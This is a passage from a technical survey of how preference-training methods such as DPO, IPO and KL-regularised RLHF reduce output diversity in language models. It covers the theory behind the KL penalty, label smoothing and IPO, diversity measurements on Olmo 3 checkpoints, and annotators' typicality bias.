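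The formula also implies that if a thousand paraphrases have exactly the same reward, they keep the relative proportions they had under the reference policy, whatever the beta. The optimal policy concentrates on high-reward responses, but it concentrates on a single text only if that text's reward is clearly above the rest.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues had credited the same penalty with maintaining diversity, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that it prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. That probability could be one in a million, so the proof rules out only the kind of collapse in which some of these responses become impossible.

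Removing the KL penalty makes the optimal policy more concentrated. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that correctly records a 51% to 49% preference between two responses. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the response that 51% prefer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty counteracts it with a strength that developers have to tune.

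Slocum and colleagues have a narrower point that survives this objection. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the second term rewards text that the reference policy finds likely. Beta multiplies both, so a developer who raises it to get more variety also keeps the model closer to the reference. The proposed remedy is a modified loss that gives each term its own coefficient.

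A developer could also train with a beta of 1, but higher values of beta have often produced weaker models, as in the experiments of Qu and colleagues. It is therefore realistic to assume the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical, and at those values the optimal policy is very concentrated wherever people's preferences are clearly lopsided.

### Lopsided reference probabilities

So far the reference policy has given the two responses equal probability. Xiao and colleagues study the case where it gives one a higher probability. They set beta to 1, which removes the amplification, and assume a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. The optimal odds are then the odds among raters multiplied by the odds under the reference policy. If 80% of people prefer the first response but the reference policy is 99 times as likely to give the second, the optimal odds are 4 to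 99, and the model gives the popular response only 4% of the time. They call the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores one side's preference, *preference collapse*.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether such lopsided references occur. Using Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared the responses' probabilities. For many prompts, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in the responses' length are responsible.

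This measurement is weak evidence of collapse because it compares individual texts, whereas the concern is about opinions or kinds of answer. Suppose a model expresses one opinion in a single wording with probability 0.5, and the opposite opinion in a thousand wordings with probability 0.0005 each. The odds between any two texts with opposite opinions are 1,000 to 1, yet the model expresses each opinion half the time. If 80% of raters prefer the first opinion in any wording, the optimum at a beta of 1 expresses it 80% of the time, so the skew between individual texts doesn't distort the balance between opinions.

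Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative target that drops the reference policy and makes each text's probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. In this example, the odds of the popular opinion to the other would become 4 to 1,000, because the other has more wordings. Meaningless strings outnumber sensible text by far more than that. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B towards this target with reinforcement learning, its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is per token, rose to about 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. They then restricted the target to texts that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. The reference policy can carry a bias into the trained model, but it also supplies the information about which strings are language.

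Xiao and colleagues find the same amplification as Slocum and colleagues when beta is below 1. At a beta of 0.1, a preference of more than 70% becomes a probability above 99%. They add that a small beta may help if the learned reward is inaccurate, because dividing the reward by beta can correct its scale. This works only if the reward model understates the gaps between responses. It does not apply to DPO with exactly known preferences, because the implicit reward at the minimum of the loss already has the right scale.

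### Reward gaps and the direction of the KL divergence

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It concludes that the optimum of the RLHF objective often isn't diverse, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. By the paper's demanding standard, a distribution is diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability.

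In their first case, two responses are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1. With a beta of 0.001, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning, the better response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Neither the reward gap nor the beta fits DPO well. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means the better response is preferred 52.5% of the time. With that gap, the better response becomes only 2.7 times as likely as the other at a beta of 0.1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.01.

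Their second case concerns equal rewards, as in mathematics, where every correct answer may earn 1 and every wrong one 0. The ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers then stays the same as under the reference, so changing beta doesn't help the rarer one catch up. This is a failure of diversity by the standard of GX-Chen and colleagues. But the optimum also keeps whatever variety the reference had among correct answers, so a developer who starts from a varied model has less reason to worry about this case than the paper's title suggests.

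When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, beta determines which response is more likely. In one simulation, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference favours the first by 1.9 nats. The two are equally likely at a beta of $0.25/1.9 \approx 0.13$. The first is more likely at a higher beta and the second at a lower one. The optimal policy gives both a substantial probability only when beta is near 0.13. In another simulation, a high beta spread probability over more of the good responses but also left more on bad ones.

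A popular explanation of collapse blames the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF uses the *reverse* divergence, which averages over the trained policy's output. The *forward* divergence averages over the reference policy's output instead. Textbooks describe the reverse form as "mode seeking", because minimising it tends to fit one peak of a distribution, and the forward form as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast comes from fitting a distribution too simple to match the target, such as one bell curve for a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either divergence, so what matters is the shape of the optimum. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

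$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

For the 80% majority with an indifferent reference, this formula gives odds of about 3 to 1 at a beta of 1, 28 to 1 at 0.1 and 280 to 1 at 0.01. At the same betas, the reverse penalty gave odds of 4 to 1, a million to 1 and 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1. At a small fixed beta, the direction of the penalty therefore matters far more than one would expect from the claim of GX-Chen and colleagues that coverage depends mainly on other factors. Their claim holds in a weaker sense, because odds of 28 to 1 still leave the minority's choice with under 4% of the probability, a reverse penalty with a larger beta can produce the same odds, and both penalties preserve the reference's proportions when rewards are equal. The abstract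 of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of regulariser among the factors that jointly define the optimum.

The question remains open in related work. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that research on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has neglected using other divergences to prevent loss of diversity. Xiao and colleagues show that no divergence in the broad family they consider removes the influence of a lopsided reference.

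### One label per pair

All of this assumes that the data show the exact share of people who prefer each response. If they do, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, every response sometimes wins. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a policy minimising the loss then keeps some probability on every response in the data that the reference can produce. A dataset with one label per pair is different, because one response in each pair always wins.

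Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised an early objection to DPO on this basis in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. For a pair with a single label, the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling towards zero as the margin $m$ grows, so it has no finite minimiser. Changing $\beta$ changes how fast the curve flattens but can't create a minimum. The coefficient meant to control the distance from the reference policy therefore has no influence on where training would eventually end.

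If 80% of people prefer the first response, a single label records 100% for one response, and one time in five it is the less preferred one. Even with three independent labels per pair, all three agree about half the time. Azar and colleagues expect this overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, which can produce so many responses that few will appear in the data more than once.

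In principle, RLHF has the same flaw. A reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would have to assign infinite reward gaps, and the KL penalty would then have no effect. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and the gaps stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

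*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves the objection formally. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, every margin is infinite at every global minimiser, for any positive beta. Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's can be infinite only if the dispreferred response has probability zero.

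The probability of the preferred response can end up almost anywhere. It could approach one, stay at its original value, or shrink towards zero as long as the probability of the dispreferred response shrinks faster. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that, in general, the loss puts one constraint on two unknown probabilities. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the missing constraint to a simplification of the regulariser, which in its complete form would also cover responses outside the labelled pairs.

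Infinite margins therefore don't imply mode collapse. If a prompt has one labelled pair and millions of other plausible responses, reducing the dispreferred response's probability to zero moves only a small amount of probability and may leave the rest of the distribution as varied as before. The policy collapses if the preferred response takes all the remaining probability, but the loss on that pair doesn't require this.

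### IPO and its finite margin

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. They keep the KL penalty, with a coefficient $\tau$, but replace the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a random alternative, drawn from the distribution $\mu$ that produced the training responses. Call this probability $p(y \succ \mu)$. It can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply infinite rewards. The best policy has the same form as before:

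$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu)/\tau\big)$$

For any two responses, the margin under this policy is $\big(p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)\big)/\tau$. The difference of probabilities is unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that, averaged over the data, one can replace it in a squared loss with the recorded label, 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. Each pair then contributes two terms, one for each order of its responses:

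$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so training pulls every margin towards $1/(2\tau)$. The target is 5 nats when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 50 nats when $\tau$ is 0.01.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and IPO with small bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions rather than generating text. With two actions, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference for the first action, DPO's optimal policy always chooses the first action, while IPO's chooses it with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% when $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% when $\tau = 0.1$.

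They also trained policies on three actions, with a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, for 18,000 Adam steps per run. DPO converged on always choosing A at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO's policy stayed spread out when $\tau$ was large. With a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimises the IPO loss chooses A, B and C with probabilities 45%, 32% and 23% when $\tau$ is 1, and chooses A with probability 96% when $\tau$ is 0.1.

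IPO makes the optimum finite but not necessarily diverse. When 80% of people prefer the first of two responses, the optimal odds of the first over the second are $e^{0.3/\tau}$, which is about 20 to 1 for a $\tau$ of 0.1 and 10¹³ to 1 for a $\tau$ of 0.01. With more than two responses, the optimum also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence.

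IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, so a policy with zero IPO loss on a pair can still favour the dispreferred response. Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the reference favours that response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, a gap of 20 nats in the reference shrinks to 15.

IPO also doesn't determine where probability goes. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, its loss controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair, not how close either stays to its reference probability. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix with three actions, of which the data cover only two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two is a global minimum. If that ratio is 4 to 1, the policy could give the two rated actions 40% and 10% and the unrated one 50%, or it could give them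 4% and 1% and the unrated one 95%. Azar and colleagues also prove that the minimum is unique when the training data cover every response that the reference policy can produce, but a dataset for a language model can't meet that condition.

### Early stopping, label smoothing and shared parameters

Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit the overfitting. It also means that beta still affects the result. In the simplified model of training from the previous section, with the learning rate scaled so that all runs start with equally large updates, a run that reaches a margin of 20 nats at a beta of 0.1 would reach about 4 nats at a beta of 1 and 38 nats at 0.01. The claim that DPO ignores beta is therefore misleading for a run of ordinary length, although it is correct in the limit of infinite training.

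The drawback of early stopping is that the distance from the reference depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on the objective. Developers have to choose when to stop, and the loss on held-out pairs is an imperfect guide, as Liu, Liu and Cohan showed with their degenerate model. Early stopping also helps less when preferences are known exactly. Xiao and colleagues note that it reduces the bias they describe but leaves the biased target in place.

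Label smoothing is a more direct repair. It treats each label as wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$, so the loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The second term grows with the margin, and the minimum is at $m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This is the earlier result with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of the majority's share. The margin is finite but can be very large. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it is 22 nats at a beta of 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion, and 220 nats at a beta of 0.01. Lowering DPO's target to IPO's 5 nats at a coefficient of 0.1 would require assuming that 38% of labels are wrong. Smoothing still constrains only the margin, so it doesn't determine how the remaining probability is distributed.

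A third reply is that the theorem assumes each response has its own parameter. In a neural network all responses share parameters, so widening one margin may narrow another, and the network may be unable to push all of them to infinity. The three-action experiment shows that sharing alone does not prevent collapse. A and B each appear in two pairs there, and DPO still converged on a single action because one ranking satisfies all three labels. If C had beaten A instead, the labels would have formed a cycle, the three margins would have had to sum to zero, and the reference policy would have minimised the loss.

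Whether the margins can grow without limit depends on whether some setting of the parameters puts every pair in the right order. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) recalls the standard result for logistic regression, the simplest model with this kind of loss. When a perfect classifier exists, the parameters settle on a direction and can keep growing in that direction while the loss keeps falling. Contradictory labels prevent this only if the model can't satisfy them all, and a network large enough to memorise each pair can satisfy conflicting judgments about different texts. Sharing parameters across pairs therefore may not limit the margins, though it does help determine where the lost probability goes.

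## Diversity measured in models trained with DPO

Training usually stops long before a model reaches the optimum of the DPO loss, so the optimum only roughly predicts how a real model behaves. Researchers therefore measure diversity by sampling many responses from trained models and comparing them. The results depend on the diversity measure, the sampling temperature and the baseline model. The baseline matters because a model may have lost much of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before DPO began.

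### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure, *distinct n-grams*, divides the number of different word sequences in a set of responses by the total number of sequences. Longer texts repeat more sequences, so researchers often use an expectation-adjusted version (EAD), which divides by the number of different sequences expected from random draws at that length. Both measures compare only wording, so ten paraphrases of one idea score as varied, and so does gibberish.

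Embedding measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate network, such as Sentence-BERT, turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. A score near 0 suggests that the responses mean nearly the same thing. Two responses on one topic can get similar vectors even when they take opposite sides, so some studies add a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use an NLI score that is near 0 when responses imply each other and above 1 when they contradict each other on balance. They acknowledge that a high score may reflect either a range of opinions or an incoherent model.

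Other measures estimate how many different kinds of response a model gives. Researchers can count semantic clusters of responses or compute the Vendi score, which measures the number of kinds on a continuous scale. For 16 responses, the score runs from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are unrelated. Small samples easily miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 2% will be missing from 16 samples 72% of the time.

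Entropy can be computed from a model's token probabilities without judging how similar its responses are, but it mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints of one model after increasing amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024. Allowing several attempts at mathematics problems instead of one raised the share solved by 13.7 points at the first checkpoint, 15.3 at the second and 11.2 at the third. Useful variety, as measured by this gain, increased between the first two checkpoints even though entropy fell by a third.

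The measures can also move in opposite directions during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled stories from one version of Olmo 3 before and after DPO. EAD, which measures how varied the wording is, rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while embedding diversity, which measures how varied the content is, fell from 0.240 to 0.205.

Any of these scores can measure diversity among responses to one prompt or across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured within-prompt diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results, and across-prompt diversity by scoring 500 responses together, one from each prompt. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt would have no within-prompt diversity, but its answers could still vary across prompts. The across-prompt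 score is better at detecting stylistic habits, such as opening every answer with the same phrase.

### A PPO study cited as evidence about DPO

Kirk and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 responses from the supervised model. They did not train a DPO model, but Slocum and colleagues cite the study among their evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite it to show that post-trained models are less varied than their base models, but Kirk and colleagues mainly compared PPO with the supervised model.

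Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and sampled from it at temperature 1. Among responses to the same prompt, PPO gave much lower EAD and embedding diversity than supervised fine-tuning. The drop across different prompts was small. NLI scores did not differ meaningfully in either case. On EAD and embeddings, best-of-16 sampling was about as diverse across prompts as the supervised model, or more diverse. It used the same reward model as PPO, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's lower diversity across prompts.

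Initial tests on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences in diversity. The metrics may have missed a difference, since they were designed for short texts and PPO models tend to write longer answers. The result at least shows that the narrowing found in summaries doesn't automatically extend to other tasks.

When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty in PPO training, within-prompt diversity and performance both fell, although the theory in the previous section implies that a larger penalty preserves more variety. They offer no theoretical explanation. If PPO training can differ this much from its theoretical optimum, DPO training may also differ from its own, so DPO's diversity needs to be measured directly.

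### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all derived from one base model, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and removed any reasoning text before scoring the final answers.

The models belong to three lineages. *Think* models reason at length before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. *Instruct* models answer directly. Their supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and reinforcement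 learning followed. *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

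In the Think lineage, DPO removed very little diversity, and reinforcement learning restored the same amount. In the Instruct lineage, DPO accounts for about 35% of the total loss and supervised fine-tuning for about 58%. But these shares omit a partial recovery before DPO. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Fine-tuning on broader data restored 24 points, and DPO then removed 23.

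In relative terms, too, DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct model (37% of what remained) than from the Think model (11%). Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model had little to lose. They say both responses in a pair lie near the peak of a collapsed model's distribution, so the gradients are small. This explanation is uncertain because the pairs come from a fixed dataset and don't become more alike when the model narrows, and because the sigmoid weight starts at one half in both lineages.

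The preference data are another possible explanation. Instruct's DPO data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, while Think's did not include either. Separating the two explanations would require running DPO on both fine-tuned models with the same data and settings. Each stage also has only one checkpoint, so small changes could be accidents of a particular training run.

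The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are some of the embedding scores before and after DPO:

| Task | Base | Instruct before DPO | Instruct after DPO | Think before DPO | Think after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.119 | 0.074 |
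| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| User requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.061 | 0.052 |

In the Instruct lineage, DPO cut the diversity of news summaries by 71% and of predicted program outputs by 69%. For stories and contested topics, where a loss of variety is most worrying, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity far more than DPO did. On stories, fine-tuning removed 49% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 9%. DPO hardly changed diversity on WildBench. It raised diversity on GSM8K for Instruct, and slightly on three mathematics and coding tasks for Think.

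Earlier work reached conflicting conclusions about which training stage reduces diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that DPO caused the steepest drop in diversity in narrative writing, while Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of diversity in reasoning tasks to supervised fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of individual tokens and of whole outputs.

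*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes another such result, by Liu, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced only one semantic cluster. The Olmo figures for TruthfulQA show the same pattern in the Instruct lineage but not in the Think lineage, where most of the loss came before DPO. These studies may disagree because their models were in different states before DPO.

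### Supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model too diverse

A base model may be more varied than the people it should resemble, so a loss of diversity relative to it isn't necessarily a defect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) instead compare models with a human or synthetic target. They measure the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $p$ over possible answers, it is $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$.

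Their main statistic is the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by the target's. Collision probability is the chance that two sampled answers are the same. If people split evenly between two answers, it is 0.5. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.82, so the ratio is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. For long texts, where exact matches are rare, they use a similarity score instead.

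Suppose one fine-tunes the same model many times on different samples from the target $p$. Let $q$ be the fitted distribution in one of these runs and $b$ the difference between the average fit and the target. The expected error in the collision probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p^{\top} b$$

The first term, the variance between runs, can only make the model look narrower than the target, as can the squared bias. The last term can have either sign. If people choose between two answers 90% to 10% but every fitted model chooses them equally often, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.32 and the last term is −0.64. The model's collision probability is then 0.32 too low, which means the model is too diverse. Fine-tuning on limited data therefore has no built-in tendency towards collapse.

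Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families, using responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four had ratios close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the high and low ratios towards 1.

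They also prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the target can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model. This bound can be informative for a survey answer, since a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the difference to 0.1. It quickly becomes useless for longer texts, because a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible difference.

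These results are compatible with the large losses of diversity in Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the diversity of its training data, and the answers of two teacher models probably cover a narrow range. But with DPO, more preference data doesn't pull the model towards the distribution of human responses. Skobelev and colleagues note that the distortions built into the preference objective remain however much data there is.

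### Narrowing that sampling settings cannot undo

Decoding settings can make a model's outputs less diverse than its unadjusted probabilities would. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which turns probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens into 91% and 9%. They also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach 95% of the probability. At that temperature, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 97.5% and 2.5%, and if the threshold is applied afterwards, the second token never appears. The diversity scores therefore apply only to those settings.

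Temperature alone can't account for the most extreme cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which a model should choose each option equally often. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the most likely option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. The study traces the problem to post-training for instruction following but doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

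Raising the temperature also damages longer texts. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and sampled 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The stories were well written, but the doctor's name, the doctor's gender and the family relationship were often the same from one story to the next. At a temperature of 1.4 these details varied more, but many responses contained strings that weren't words.

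Response format may also affect diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as finding that chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, reduce diversity. They also tested format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that this never restores diversity and that the collapse is in the models' weights.

Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the final Think model summarized without reasoning, its diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, where the base model scored 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news articles. Summary quality also fell sharply, so some of the added variety may come from bad summaries. Still, part of the apparent collapse on this task depends on the format.

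### How much of the lost variety was mistakes

Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all responses with that of correct responses only, on six tasks with checkable answers, to find out how much of the lost diversity was only the removal of errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct responses. The figure was 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and under 10% for another. These figures cover post-training as a whole, so we can't use them to work out how much of DPO's own effect was error removal.

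The remaining narrowing has practical drawbacks. A common way to improve accuracy is majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for Think. Think was already right 93% of the time with a single sample, so it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test.

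A model can also produce less variety overall but more variety among its good answers. For example, in 16 attempts, a base model might give four good answers, all different, while a preference-trained model gives 16 good answers of six different kinds. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models retained more diversity than others when only high-quality outputs counted. This is probably the best reason to doubt that lower diversity scores always mean a worse model.

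Quality also complicates comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning, because a model that has changed little from its base will keep most of its diversity. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 80% for Instruct. On stories they did no better than the base model, while Think and Instruct beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons.

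Karouzos and colleagues report one comparison at similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. But the Think model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and was answering in an unfamiliar format, so the difference can't be attributed to DPO.

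Reinforcement learning can also reduce diversity. On GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's diversity, but the stage after DPO reduced it by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that response entropy fell continuously during RLHF.

### Annotators' taste for familiar text

The explanations so far concern the training method and the data for supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of diversity to the preference labels. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may choose the more conventional of two equally good responses. A model that learns their preferences perfectly would also learn this *typicality bias*.

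A small change to the reward makes the consequence clear. Suppose the reward consists of a response's quality, $s(x,y)$, plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times its log probability under the reference policy, which serves as a measure of familiarity. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,s(x,y)/\beta}$$

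The optimal policy therefore favors the more familiar of two equally good responses more strongly than the reference policy does. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and one response is ten times as likely as the other under the reference, annotators prefer the more likely one only 56% of the time. But at a beta of 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the optimal policy makes that response 100 times as likely as the other. At a beta of 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the ratio is 100 billion.

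Zhang, Yu and colleagues report finding the bias in preference datasets. Skobelev and colleagues describe the evidence as showing that annotators favoured responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses were matched on correctness. This is good evidence that the labels correlate with likelihood, but weaker evidence that annotators prefer familiar text because it is familiar. A more likely response may also be clearer or better written, even if it is no more correct.

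The bias can't be the whole explanation, because the Olmo 3 Think model lost 62% of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before it had seen any preference pairs. Preference data could still have contributed indirectly if the teacher models' own training had made their answers less diverse and the Think model learned from those answers.

The training objective also affects how much a model's outputs narrow on the same preference data. When Slocum and colleagues trained the Mistral model with their modified loss instead of DPO, its doctor stories were more varied and had fewer corrupted words than DPO's stories sampled at a high temperature. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding a curiosity bonus to PPO raised diversity scores by 17% for Gemma-2B and 6% for Gemma-7B compared with ordinary PPO. This is expected from the formula above, in which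 the effect of the bias depends on beta as well as on the annotators.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which is to ask the model for several responses with a probability for each. They report that this avoids mode collapse, which suggests that a model can still produce varied answers after post-training but is unlikely to do so when asked for only one.

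## Falling likelihood of preferred responses: measurements and harm

DPO reduces diversity in some models, and it can also make the preferred responses less likely, as several research groups have reported since early 2024. Whether this harms the model depends on which responses become more likely instead. In some experiments these were near-synonyms of the preferred response, and in others they were answers that the training was supposed to discourage.

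### What counts as displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term and defined it. Let $\pi_{\text{init}}$ be the policy before preference training and $\pi_{\text{fin}}$ the policy afterwards, and suppose that training has lowered the loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)$$

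For a single pair, the condition is $\log \pi_{\text{fin}}(y_w \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)$.

The mean log-likelihood of preferred responses can rise even when most of them become less likely. If nine responses lose 1 nat each and the tenth gains 20, the mean rises by 1.1 nats. Long responses also have more influence on the mean. A change of 0.1 nats per token changes the log-likelihood of a 500-token response by 50 nats, but that of a 50-token response by only 5.

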